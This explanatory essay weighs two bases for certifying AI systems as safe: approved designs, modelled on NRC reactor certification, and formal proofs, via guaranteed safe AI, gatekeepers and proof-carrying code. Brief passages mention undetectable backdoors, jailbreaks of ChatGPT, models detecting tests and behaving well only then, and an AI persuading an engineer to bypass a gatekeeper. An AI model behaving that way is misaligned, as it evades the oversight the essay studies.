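# Approved designs or formal proofs: on what basis should AI systems be certified as safe?

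## Two ways of deciding that an AI system is safe enough to certify

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. In many industries, a product must be certified before anyone may sell or use it. An aircraft, for instance, may not enter service until a government has certified it as airworthy. Some AI researchers, and the head of at least one large AI company, now want a similar requirement for AI systems, but there is no agreement on what the basis for certification should be. An authority could approve a standard design in advance, as nuclear regulators do with reactors, and certify later systems that conform to it. Or it could require a mathematical proof that the system stays within stated limits and under human control.

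### What a certificate does

A government agency, or a body it appoints, usually issues the certificate. The certificate applies to a product or its design and allows the maker to sell the product or put it to use, while a licence applies to the company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants both kinds of control. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, which his research centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, he called for licensing of AI providers, for registration of hardware, software and possibly large training runs, and for safety requirements that every system must meet before deployment.

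The testimony is most definite about who bears the burden of proof. Russell argued that in nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches, the provider must show that a product meets the safety criteria before it can be sold. The burden of proof matters more for AI than for a simple product like a sandwich. If nobody can tell whether an AI system is dangerous, it will reach the market if the regulator must prove danger, but not if the provider must prove safety.

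### Fixing the means or fixing the result

An examiner needs a rule to check the product against, and regulators write such rules in two styles. A prescriptive rule specifies how the product must be built, while a performance-based rule specifies what it must achieve and leaves the means open. For example, a building code can require a timber floor beam of a certain span to be at least 20 centimetres thick, or it can require the floor to bear a certain load without sagging past a set limit.

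The first rule is easy to check with a tape measure, and two inspectors will get the same answer. But an inspector following it would reject a slim steel beam that is more than strong enough to carry the load and approve a thick timber beam that is rotten inside. The load rule avoids both mistakes but is harder to check, because someone has to do a calculation or pile sandbags on the floor.

An engineer calculated that timber 20 centimetres thick would carry the load over that span, and the drafters of the code wrote that figure down. A good prescriptive rule therefore records the result of a performance calculation so that nobody has to repeat it, and the rule stays good for as long as builders use the same sort of timber.

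Certifying an AI system because it conforms to an approved design is a prescriptive approach, while requiring a proof is a performance-based approach that severely restricts what counts as evidence. Tests, a clean record and expert opinion may all suggest that a system is safe, but none of them can replace a required proof.

### What a proof needs

A formal proof is a computer-checkable mathematical derivation showing that a system, as described, satisfies a specification. The specification states exactly what the system must or must never do, and it is easy to get wrong. For example, a specification for a program that sorts a list of names is incomplete if it requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, because a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same names as the input.

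If a system acts on its surroundings, the proof also needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of those surroundings that the proof assumes to be true. Suppose the specification for a car's braking controller is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle. If the car travels at speed *v*, and the brakes respond after a delay *t* and then slow the car at a rate of at least *a*, the car stops within a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. A controller that always starts braking while the obstacle is further away than that satisfies the specification. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the distance is about 43 metres. On ice the deceleration might be 1.5 metres per second squared, and the car would then need about 143 metres. The derivation is still valid, but its world model assumes more grip than the ice provides,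 so the car could hit the obstacle.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a division of labour he calls vericoding. A human writes the specification, and an AI system writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The human then runs a small proof checker on the result, and does not have to write the proof or even follow it.

All this is easiest to picture for a program written by hand, such as the braking controller. A reviewer can point to the line that compares two distances and to the clause of the specification it serves. A learned system, such as the neural network behind a chatbot, has no such line, because its behaviour comes from parameters set in training and not from rules that a programmer wrote. Russell told the senators that training makes quintillions of small adjustments to billions or trillions of these parameters to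 improve the network's performance on its data. The version of ChatGPT he discussed had 175 billion. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every parameter, but they will not find a passage that corresponds to "do not help with a biological weapon". If the network has such a rule at all, it may be spread across many parameters that also do other things. Russell called these networks black boxes for this reason, though he noted that hundreds of research papers had tried to work out what goes on inside.

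Testing from the outside only partly fills the gap. Russell's group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, and found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. Other work he cited showed that a company that trains a network for a customer can plant a backdoor the customer cannot detect. Anyone who knows of the backdoor can then obtain any output by supplying the right input. In both cases, an examiner could have seen excellent test results. These findings don't rule out proofs about networks in principle, since a network is an exact mathematical function, but they do mean that an examiner cannot check a network against a list of requirements clause by clause.

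### Russell's testimony of July 2023

Both bases for certification appear in the testimony, and neither was ready for use. A rule on approved designs could require developers to follow "an accepted template with reasonably guaranteed safety properties", as happens with standard nuclear designs, but Russell told the senators that the technical understanding for such a rule was still lacking. He did not think existing methods were an adequate substitute. In one of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. This makes bad answers less common but does not eliminate them. Russell said that nuclear reactors of that quality would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

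In a footnote, Russell considered one candidate for a required template, the assistance game from his own research, in which a machine tries to serve a person's preferences while still learning what they are. He called it a theoretical framework for provably safe AI but said the technology was far from developed enough to provide such a template.

The performance-based route also had a gap. Russell said that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit only those systems that threaten human existence. He has since explained the difficulty by comparing AI systems with aircraft. The main requirement for an aircraft can be stated in one sentence, which is that it should not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to. A general-purpose AI system has so many uses, and can do harm in so many ways, that nobody is close to writing a comparable sentence for it.

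As a fallback, Russell proposed a list of things that no system on the market may do, including copying itself, breaking into other computers, defaming real people and giving guidance on biological weapons. A system that did any of them would have to come off the market. Providers would also have to build in an effective way of terminating a system and all its copies. This is one part of controllability, the ability of authorised people to interrupt, correct, redirect or shut down a system. Russell described these requirements as necessary but not sufficient for safety, so a certificate based on them alone would provide little assurance.

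Near the end of his testimony, Russell proposed using proof to address a different problem, which is that some people will deploy unsafe systems on purpose. Policing the spread of software seemed to him essentially impossible, but advanced chips are easier to police because very few companies make them, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He therefore suggested that the hardware check each piece of software before running it. In the simple version, the machine looks for a cryptographic signature from an authorised producer, much as web browsers already do. In the stronger version, the software comes with a proof of its safety and the machine checks the proof. Computer scientists have called this idea proof-carrying code since the 1990s. Russell preferred it because signatures require somebody to decide which producers to authorise, while a proof concerns the software itself,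 whoever made it, and so would do without "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities".

This last claim seems too strong. The machine would check a proof of some particular property, but somebody has to choose that property and revise it when it turns out to be wrong. Authority would move from judging products to writing the specification, and whoever writes it would have a good deal of power. That may well be an improvement, since a small company would not have to wait for an official to examine its product. But if the property is to cover the gravest risks, it looks very much like the criterion that Russell said nobody knows how to write, earlier in the same document. A machine could check narrower properties in the meantime.

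### Russell's views before and since

The idea of proof goes back at least to Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that machines should pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which restates the book's principles, calls this uncertainty crucial to building systems of any level of intelligence that are provably beneficial to people. Such systems would respond to human values "by their very constitution". The guarantee would therefore apply only to machines built this way, and AI at the time was not. Russell said in a 2020 keynote that existing frameworks and models did not yet allow provably beneficial AI, as the UN's telecommunications agency reported in *Is ‘provably beneficial’ AI possible?*

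The Berkeley centre that Russell founded in 2016 still advocates provably beneficial systems, according to *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026). But his recent public statements focus less on how to build the machines and more on how safe they must be. *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (AFP, 2025) reports that he demanded such guarantees against mass harm to humans. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he asked governments at an AI summit to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, which is almost purely a performance-based rule.

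Russell's fullest recent statement on certification was a September 2026 reply in the *Guardian* to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the reply, Russell objected that safety requirements cannot depend on how much time a slowdown provides. He gave the example of a new aircraft, which enters service when it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He partly agreed with Amodei, whose essay, on Russell's reading, would require models above a given level of capability to be certified as meeting defined safety criteria.

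Russell also said that the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems should be about one in 100 million a year, InternetUA reports, and that some company heads put it at one in ten or one in five. If failures came at a constant rate, an examiner would need roughly 300 million years of operation without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below Russell's target. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but copies of one network share its flaws, so their clean records are not independent. Anyone who accepts Russell's number therefore has to get most of the assurance from something other than testing, and the obvious alternatives are proof and knowledge of the design.

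### Where the two bases meet

The two approaches can overlap. Russell told the Senate that developers would eventually produce provably safe forms of AI, "which can then be mandated". Such a mandate would be a prescriptive rule justified by a proof. The examiner of a later system would check that it matched the approved form and might never read the proof, just as a building inspector can check dimensions with a tape measure without seeing the load calculation.

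Some formal proofs also depend on how a system is designed. One line of research that Russell recommended, under the name "well-founded AI", builds systems from parts with exact meanings, so that researchers can derive a system's properties from its parts and how they fit together. Another confines a system to reasoning steps that are provably sound. Proofs of these kinds hold only for systems built in these ways, not for networks trained end to end. A regulator who demanded such a proof would in effect be demanding a kind of design, even if the rule didn't specify one.

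The two approaches differ in who does the reasoning and when. With an approved design, experts establish once that the design is safe, and each later applicant shows that their system matches it. This saves a great deal of work, but the original reasoning can stop being valid without anybody noticing, as it would for the beam if builders changed to a weaker timber. Where the rule requires a proof, applicants may submit any design, but each has to do the work of proving their own system safe.

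People who want AI systems certified disagree first about whether anyone understands a present AI design well enough to make it the standard. Those who prefer proofs still have to settle what a proof of controllability would state, and whether anyone can prove such a thing about a trained network or only about the ordinary software around it. Even a valid proof may rely on a world model that differs from the real world, and it is unclear how much a certificate is worth in that case. If certification relies on approved designs, a new system may be just as safe but not match the standard. A regulator can admit it through an equivalence finding, a decision that a different design is at least as safe as one that follows the standard, but it is unclear what would support that decision for an unfamiliar kind of AI. Some people would rely on neither basis alone. They would have the authority judge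 a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) or issue no certificates yet.

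## The case for certifying conformity to an approved design

The main argument for approved designs is that they spare scarce experts from repeating their work. Few people can judge whether a new kind of reactor or AI system is safe, and the work takes them years. If every applicant submits a different design, these experts must start again each time, or the authority must hand some of the work to less qualified reviewers.

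Supporters expect other benefits too. A company that builds to an approved design knows in advance what the authority will accept. An inspector can compare the product with a set of documents, which takes much less skill than judging a design from scratch. A small firm can buy the design from its owner, so it doesn't need a research department.

Operating experience also builds up faster when plants share a design. Ten such plants that run for 20 years without a serious accident provide 200 plant-years of evidence about the design. That is enough for 95 per cent confidence that each plant's accident rate is below about 1.5 per cent a year. If each plant had a different design, there would be only 20 plant-years of evidence about each design, and the limit would be about 15 per cent a year. The calculation assumes that accidents at different plants are independent, which is more accurate for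 accidents caused by worn pumps than for those caused by a mistake in the shared design.

### How the United States certifies a reactor design

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, introduced design certification in 1989 in regulations called Part 52. Under the older process, a company obtained a permit to build a plant and later a licence to run it, so it could finish a reactor and then have to wait for permission to start it. The NRC (2007) said it intended Part 52 to settle safety and environmental questions early and improve safety and reliability through standardization.

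Subpart B of Part 52 governs certification. Its current text is in *Standard Design Certifications* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Anyone may apply, even without a site or a customer. The eCFR defines a standard design as one that companies can use for many units or sites "without reopening or repeating the review", so the application has to cover an essentially complete plant. The application may leave out only parts that depend on the site, such as the structure that takes in cooling water.

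The applicant must explain how each system contributes to safety and estimate the risk of accidents. The applicant must also calculate the effects of radioactive material escaping from the core into the containment building, and show that a person at the site boundary would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in any two hours. The applicant states its assumptions about the site, which serve the same purpose as the world model in a formal proof. Finally, the applicant proposes inspections, tests and analyses, each with a pass mark, to check whether a finished plant matches the design.

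NRC staff then review the application, question the applicant and run their own calculations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent committee of experts, reports on the parts that concern safety. A rule the NRC issued in November 2026 focuses the committee's work on novel designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

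If the design passes, the NRC publishes a proposed certification, takes public comments and issues the certification as a regulation. The certification lasts 40 years and is renewable. A company that wants to build the design applies for a licence that refers to the certification, and the NRC must treat the issues it resolved during certification as settled. The NRC can change the certified design only through another rulemaking and only on listed grounds, such as correcting a material error or providing adequate protection of the public.

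The builder may make many changes to the design without asking the NRC, provided that they pass a screening test and that it keeps records of them. A change to the part of the design described in the regulation needs an exemption, and the NRC must consider whether the special circumstances outweigh any safety lost through reduced standardization. Before the plant may operate, the NRC must find that it has met every pass mark on the list.

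### The first plants to complete the process

Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which both use Westinghouse's AP1000 design, were the first reactors to go through the whole Part 52 process. Inspectors spent about 34,400 hours directly inspecting Unit 3 and 19,100 on Unit 4, or 44 per cent fewer, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* (2024), a set of slides on the agency's review of the project. This is good evidence for the argument from repetition, although the two units share a site and a builder, so some of the saving may have come from people having learned to work together.

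Settling questions early also seems to have worked. In *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024) found that the NRC authorised each unit to operate about a week after the company reported that all the checks were complete.

But the design did not stay fixed during construction. The project generated 195 requests to amend the licences and nine exemptions. Roberts, reporting on behalf of the plant's owners in *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, said that amendments cut Unit 3's list of checks from 875 to 398. So an approved design saved a lot of argument at the end of the project, but the NRC still had to judge changes along the way.

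### Time and cost

NuScale, an Oregon company, holds the only US certification for a small modular reactor, a type meant for factory production. It applied on the last day of 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, and staff finished their review in August 2020, within the planned 42 months. The rulemaking took almost two and a half more years, and the design was certified in January 2023 (Fortune, 2023). According to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*, the application was 12,000 pages long, with more than 2 million further pages for audits, and federal support for small modular reactors has totalled more than $400 million since 2014. NuScale said it spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing the application.

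Large reactors cost more to develop. In the post *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, NRC official Bradford (2015) wrote that designers of recent large models paid the agency roughly $50 million to $75 million in fees for each certification. She also cited a government audit that estimated that designing and certifying a reactor can cost up to $1 billion to $2 billion, most of it for research, development and testing. On those figures, the NRC's fees are less than a tenth of the total.

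The review of NuScale's next design, a more powerful version of the same module, went faster. The company completed its submission at the end of 2022, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*, and the NRC approved the design in May 2025, two months early. NRC staff can issue this kind of approval, called a standard design approval, without a rulemaking, but it gives the owner less legal protection against later changes. Anyone who wants to build the plant still needs a licence or permits, which Utility Dive reported could take 30 months or longer to obtain.

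Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how many copies are built. If a design costs $1 billion to develop and certify, that comes to $500 million per plant for two plants, but $20 million per plant for fifty. The NRC has completed licence reviews for 14 reactors under Part 52, but only the two at Vogtle have been built. An AI developer, by contrast, can make a million copies of a model at almost no cost, but the model may be out of date within a year, whereas NuScale's reactor design took six years to certify.

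### What Part 53 changes

The NRC wrote its older rules largely for big reactors cooled by ordinary water, so they fit new kinds of reactor badly, according to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). In 2019, Congress told the agency to write rules that would suit any technology. Those rules, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, 2026). They are optional and less prescriptive than the older rules, which stay in force (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). NRC officials expect Part 53 to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps to halve the cost of applying (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026).

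Part 53 still provides for both design approvals and design certifications, as set out in the eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*. But it changes the test that a design must pass to become a standard, which now depends more on what the reactor achieves and less on whether it has the parts that a water-cooled reactor would have. A regulator can therefore judge the first plant by its performance and later ones by their conformity to the standard design.

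In July 2026 the NRC also proposed loosening its control over designs it has already certified. The proposal would stop the agency from changing a certified design merely to increase standardization, and would let builders make some changes to the certified description without an exemption, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency hopes to have a final version around the turn of the year. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC supports the proposal with the example of Vogtle, where the owners had to seek amendments for changes with very little bearing on safety.

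### Four objections

Critics say that a standard freezes a technology, and Part 53 is good evidence for them. It took seven years to get from Congress's instruction to a working rule, in an industry where a plant may run for 60 years. Supporters can reply that Part 52 always allowed innovative designs, that owners can amend a certified design, and that an authority can approve several designs at once. These replies are adequate for reactors, but AI developers release new models every few months, and a standard that took even two years to approve would describe systems that few people still wanted. Some supporters would accept this because they think nobody should release systems faster than experts can examine them. They should defend the slowness as part of their proposal.

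Certifying conformity to an approved design need not let established companies write the standard to suit themselves. In reactor certification, the applicant writes the design and proposes the checks, but the NRC must find the checks sufficient and the public can comment. Rival companies can also have their own designs certified, so no firm controls the only standard. Cost is a greater obstacle than favouritism, since NuScale spent $500 million on its application and a newcomer without its backers could hardly have done the same.

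Regulators' familiarity with a technology also favours established firms. In a comment under Bradford's post, Rod Adams, who once ran a company developing an unconventional reactor, complained that developers of such reactors have to pay the NRC's hourly fees while they teach its staff how the technology works. He estimated that teaching a class of 20 regulators would cost $5,600 an hour. Reviewers of AI would probably also learn on the largest companies' models, and a firm with a different approach would have to pay to teach them. A government could pay for this instead, and could require owners of approved designs to license them to small firms at a fair price. Without such a requirement, a small firm saves on research only if a larger one agrees to license its design.

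Firms may also meet the letter of a standard but miss its purpose. At Vogtle, the wording of the standards mostly hindered honest work. Nist and Lopez-Santiago found that some checks had pass marks that were too strict or used undefined terms, and that the NRC and the builder spent time settling what they meant. The review recommended that inspectors sample safety-related work across the whole site instead of working through a list of items chosen years earlier. This was meant to save time, but sampling also makes it harder to prepare only the items that will be inspected. Cheating on a physical test has limits, since a pump that delivers the required flow in the test is able to deliver it. An AI developer, however, can train a model on the behaviour that an examiner measures, and the model may behave differently elsewhere.

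The objection about shared flaws is harder to answer. Suppose ten companies each run one AI system, and any design has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw that reviewers missed. The companies could use ten independent designs or share one.

| | Ten independent designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flawed designs in use | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Expected number of flawed systems in use | 0.1 | 0.1 |
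| Chance that at least one system is flawed | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten systems are flawed | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed. If ten systems share one design instead of each having its own, the expected number of flawed designs falls by a factor of ten, but the expected number of flawed systems stays the same, because a flaw in the shared design would affect all ten. Standardizing mainly changes how the risk is distributed. With independent designs, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one system is flawed and practically no chance that all of them are. With a shared design, there is a 99 per cent chance that no system is flawed and a 1 per cent chance that all ten have the same flaw.

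Whether a shared design or different designs are better depends on the harm. If society could cope with losing several systems but not all ten, it should want different designs. If a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, the shared design is almost ten times safer. People who fear loss of control therefore have a reason to prefer standardization, even though the risk of a common flaw is usually an argument against it.

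The table also favours diverse designs by assuming that their flaws are independent. AI companies train similar networks on similar data, so their designs probably share some flaws. If half of the 1 per cent risk came from a flaw common to all of them, the chance that all ten systems were flawed would be about 0.5 per cent, only half the chance with a shared design.

Supporters add that reviewers who have only one design to examine will find more of its flaws. The NuScale review gives this some support. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) counted 29 especially difficult issues. One concerned boron, which dissolves in the cooling water and helps to hold back the chain reaction. After the emergency cooling system opened, the boron could collect in the wrong place and allow the reaction to restart. If the reviewers and the company had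 missed this, every NuScale plant would have had the problem. If closer review cut the chance of a fatal flaw in a design shared by ten systems from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected number of flawed systems would also fall tenfold. But the chance that all ten were flawed would still be one in a thousand, far higher than if their designs were independent.

A better reply is that a fault found at one plant can lead to repairs at all the others. When the NRC imposes a change on a certified design, the change applies to every plant that uses it, unless a plant has already dealt with the problem in another way. This helps only if the other plants have time to make the repair before they fail too. Reactors often do, because a flaw usually needs a local trigger, such as an equipment failure or an earthquake, to cause a failure. Copies of an AI model, however, could all receive the same harmful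 input within minutes. A developer can send out a software repair within hours, but only if someone has noticed the failure and knows how to correct it.

### Two conditions for the method to work

Certifying conformity makes sense only if the approved features are what make the system safe. In NuScale's reactor, gravity and the natural circulation of water cool the core, and the safety systems need no outside electricity. A reviewer can use physics to check that this arrangement works, and NRC regulations require the applicant to demonstrate how each safety feature performs and how the features affect one another. If the reviewers were wrong about which features make the reactor safe, later builders would copy the wrong features, and inspectors would still approve their plants.

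Small departures from the approved design must also have small effects. No two plants are identical, and the NRC screens changes by whether they would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. An engineer can judge that only if the effects of a change are predictable. Predicting them is not always easy for reactors. Work on one valve in NuScale's emergency cooling system led to numerous design changes and more analysis in the middle of the review, but the engineers could test the valve and trace what each change would do.

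Learned systems put both conditions in doubt. For most of the history of AI, researchers built systems from parts they understood and, like nuclear engineers, could usually predict whether a modification would help. Russell told the Senate in his *Written Testimony* that deep learning had ended this. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) argue in *When Code Isn’t Law* that nobody can directly audit such systems against regulations. Since the behaviour comes from training, a template that specified only the network's structure would leave out most of what matters. Two networks with the same structure can behave in opposite ways after training, one refusing to help with a weapon and the other explaining how to build it. The template could also specify the data and the training method, but its drafters would need to know which parts of these produce the safe behaviour.

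An authority could avoid the problem by certifying one finished network, with every parameter fixed. Checking conformity would then be easy, since a computer can quickly confirm that two files are identical. But the reviewers would still need some other way to judge whether the original is safe, and their work would apply only to exact copies of it, not to the developer's next model.

Many companies would also want to change their copy of the model by training it further on their own data or connecting it to other software. An inspector could measure how many parameters had changed, but not use that to tell how much the behaviour had changed. Russell pointed out that invisible alterations to a few pixels of a picture can make an image-recognition system assign it to any category an attacker chooses. This is only indirect evidence about retraining, because it involves changes to the input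 and not to the network, but it does show that a change can be tiny by an obvious measure and still have a large effect. Until there is a better measure, the authority would have to examine each altered model again or limit the certificate to unaltered copies.

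## The case for requiring a formal proof

An authority that required a formal proof would not have to judge how closely a retrained model resembled an approved one, because each version would need a valid proof to qualify. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for this position in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They say that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

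Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, make a more cautious case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of harm, for systems above some level of risk or capability. They also want less demanding methods such as testing to continue, since nobody knows how soon AI systems will reach each level of danger.

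### Why good test results are not enough

A test covers only the cases that somebody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Users can type prompts the examiners never thought of and build programs that call a model many times and feed its answers back to it, so no list of test questions covers everything they might do.

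Even a long record without failures supports only a limited conclusion. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of such a record. The record also applies only to similar roads and traffic, and traffic might change if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

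Unlike a car, a capable AI model might detect signs that it is being tested and behave well only then. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, because the model would detect those too. A proof that covers every possible input also covers the inputs of real use, so it holds whether or not the model can distinguish them from tests.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from logic that, because a computer has finitely many states, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This is correct for a precisely described machine, but the shortest proof could be far too long to write down. Even a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If an applicant fails to produce a proof, an authority can therefore only decline to certify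 the system, not conclude that it is unsafe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also appeal to the history of bridge-building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence for the value of understanding what one builds, but weaker evidence for formal proof, since civil engineers achieved most of that improvement with ordinary calculations and generous safety margins.

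### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, because a computer only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line program that checks proofs written in Metamath, a language for formal mathematics.

Tegmark's vericoding can leave both the program and the proof to an untrusted AI system, because if the program has a hidden flaw that violates the specification, the system cannot write a valid proof that the program satisfies it. Tegmark and Omohundro would not, however, let AI write the proof checker.

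Requiring a formal proof would change what a regulator needs to know. When a reactor design is unfamiliar, its developer has to pay the NRC's staff while they learn how it works. AI developers could all submit their proofs to the same checker, even if their designs were unfamiliar. Experts would still be needed to work on the specification, but they would do most of that work once for all applicants.

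### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues call their scheme guaranteed safe AI. It combines a specification, a world model and a verifier, which is a program that establishes how well the system satisfies the specification in that world model.

One proposed example concerns machines that make DNA to order. The specification would forbid sequences that somebody could use to produce a pathogen, and the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, the verifier would have to establish that the risk was below a set limit. Without a world model, the verifier could still show that the machine never makes any sequence on a fixed list, but it could not determine whether a sequence missing from the list would make people ill.

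In symbols, let *π* be the rule by which the system chooses its actions, *m* the world model and *H* the harm that the specification describes. The guarantee is that

P(*H*, given *π* and *m*) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the highest probability of harm that society will accept. An ordinary proof that the harm never happens is the case *ε* = 0. If experts disagree about the right world model, they can supply several, and the bound must then hold in every one. They can treat human behaviour in a similar way. The model lists what a person might do without saying how likely each action is, and the verifier has to cover them all.

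Some versions of "guaranteed safe AI" provide less than a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and a true upper bound on the probability of harm at level 9. A verifier at level 10 must also produce a proof short enough for people to read. But their definition of guaranteed safe AI also includes estimates that would become correct if the computer ran forever. Such an estimate may still be badly wrong when a regulator has to decide, so a rule requiring proof would have to exclude it.

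Bounds on small probabilities can also be added across deployments. If the bound is 1 in 10,000 for each deployment, the chance that at least one of 1,000 deployments causes the harm is at most 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 10 per cent. If the deployments were independent and each carried the full permitted risk, the chance would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. The 10 per cent limit holds even if they are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. This is an advantage over test records, which are hard to combine when every copy of a network has the same flaws.

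Over a million deployments, however, the same bound gives a limit of 10,000 per cent, which rules out nothing. An authority would therefore have to set an acceptable total risk and divide it among the deployments it expected. If it adopted Russell's target of one in 100 million a year for loss of control and expected 1,000 deployments a year, each would need a bound of one in 100 billion.

The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the chance of an error in it is at most *δ* at each step, a system proved safe in the model will be safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *δ*)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and a *δ* of 1 in 10,000, that is about 90 per cent. Somebody has to estimate *δ* from evidence, so the scheme still requires judgement about the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the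 world, and that their approach at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them.

### The gatekeeper

One way to apply the scheme is to put a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world. The gatekeeper lets an action through only if it comes with a valid certificate of safety. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed using advanced AI models to help experts write the world model and specification, and to search for the proofs. A small, formally verified program would check the proofs.

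Suppose an AI system manages an electricity grid and proposes to send more current down a certain line. It submits a proof that, for every level of demand in the world model, the chance of an overload in the next ten minutes is below the limit. If the proof is valid, the gatekeeper carries out the instruction. If not, a less efficient backup controller takes over, with a guarantee that covers more situations. The backup is needed because simply switching the AI system off could cause a blackout. Meanwhile, a monitor compares readings from the grid with the world model and switches to the backup if they no longer match.

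Here the proof is about an action, so nobody has to prove anything about the inside of the network that suggested it, which removes a large part of the difficulty with learned systems. The proof also has to cover only ten minutes, which is easier than covering everything the system might ever do. Dalrymple's plan included a more ambitious option, in which developers train a network to be easy to verify as a whole before anyone uses it.

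The gatekeeper will reject some safe actions because nobody found a proof in time. If this happens often, the operator will mostly be using the backup instead of the advanced AI system it paid for. The gatekeeper is also useless if the AI system can bypass it, for example by persuading an engineer to change the settings by hand. A gatekeeper seems best suited to machines with a few well-defined controls. A chatbot acts through everything it says to its users, so a world model for it would have to include how they respond.

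### How proof-carrying code works

Proof-carrying code, which Russell recommended to the Senate, is a working example of such a check for ordinary software. Necula and Lee designed it for operating systems that run untrusted programs in the kernel, the core of the system, where one bad instruction can do great damage (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996).

Take a program that receives an array, which is a numbered row of items in memory, and returns the item in the middle. The array *A* has *n* items, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1. The program has two lines:

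1. Set *k* to *n*/2, rounded down.
2. Return *A*[*k*].

If *k* falls outside the array *A*, a program that reads *A*[*k*] will read memory that belongs to somebody else. The recipient therefore starts by publishing a safety policy that allows a program to read *A*[*k*] only if 0 ≤ *k* < *n*, where *n* is the length of the array. In return, the recipient promises never to supply an empty array, so *n* ≥ 1.

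A simple procedure then works backwards through the code to compute what somebody has to prove. Line 2 reads *A*[*k*], so the procedure requires that 0 ≤ *k* < *n*. Line 1 sets *k* to *n*/2 rounded down, so the procedure substitutes that value for *k*. Finally, it adds the recipient's promise. The result is a statement about whole numbers: for every *n* ≥ 1, *n*/2 rounded down is at least 0 and less than *n*.

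The program's producer must prove this statement. Since *n* is at least 1, *n*/2 is positive, so rounding it down gives at least 0. Since *n*/2 is also less than *n*, rounding it down gives a number less than *n*. The producer writes this argument in a formal language and attaches it to the program.

The recipient recomputes the statement from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it. If it does, the program can run any number of times without further checks.

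Suppose somebody changes line 1 so that *k* is (*n* + 1)/2, rounded down. The program still stays inside any array with two or more items. But for an array with one item, *k* is 1 and the only item is number 0, so the program goes outside the array. A tester who never tried a one-item array would pass the program, however many longer arrays they tried. No valid proof exists, because the statement is false for *n* = 1. If somebody instead changed *n*/2 to *n*/3, the program would be safe, but the old proof would no longer match it, and the recipient would reject the program until a new proof arrived.

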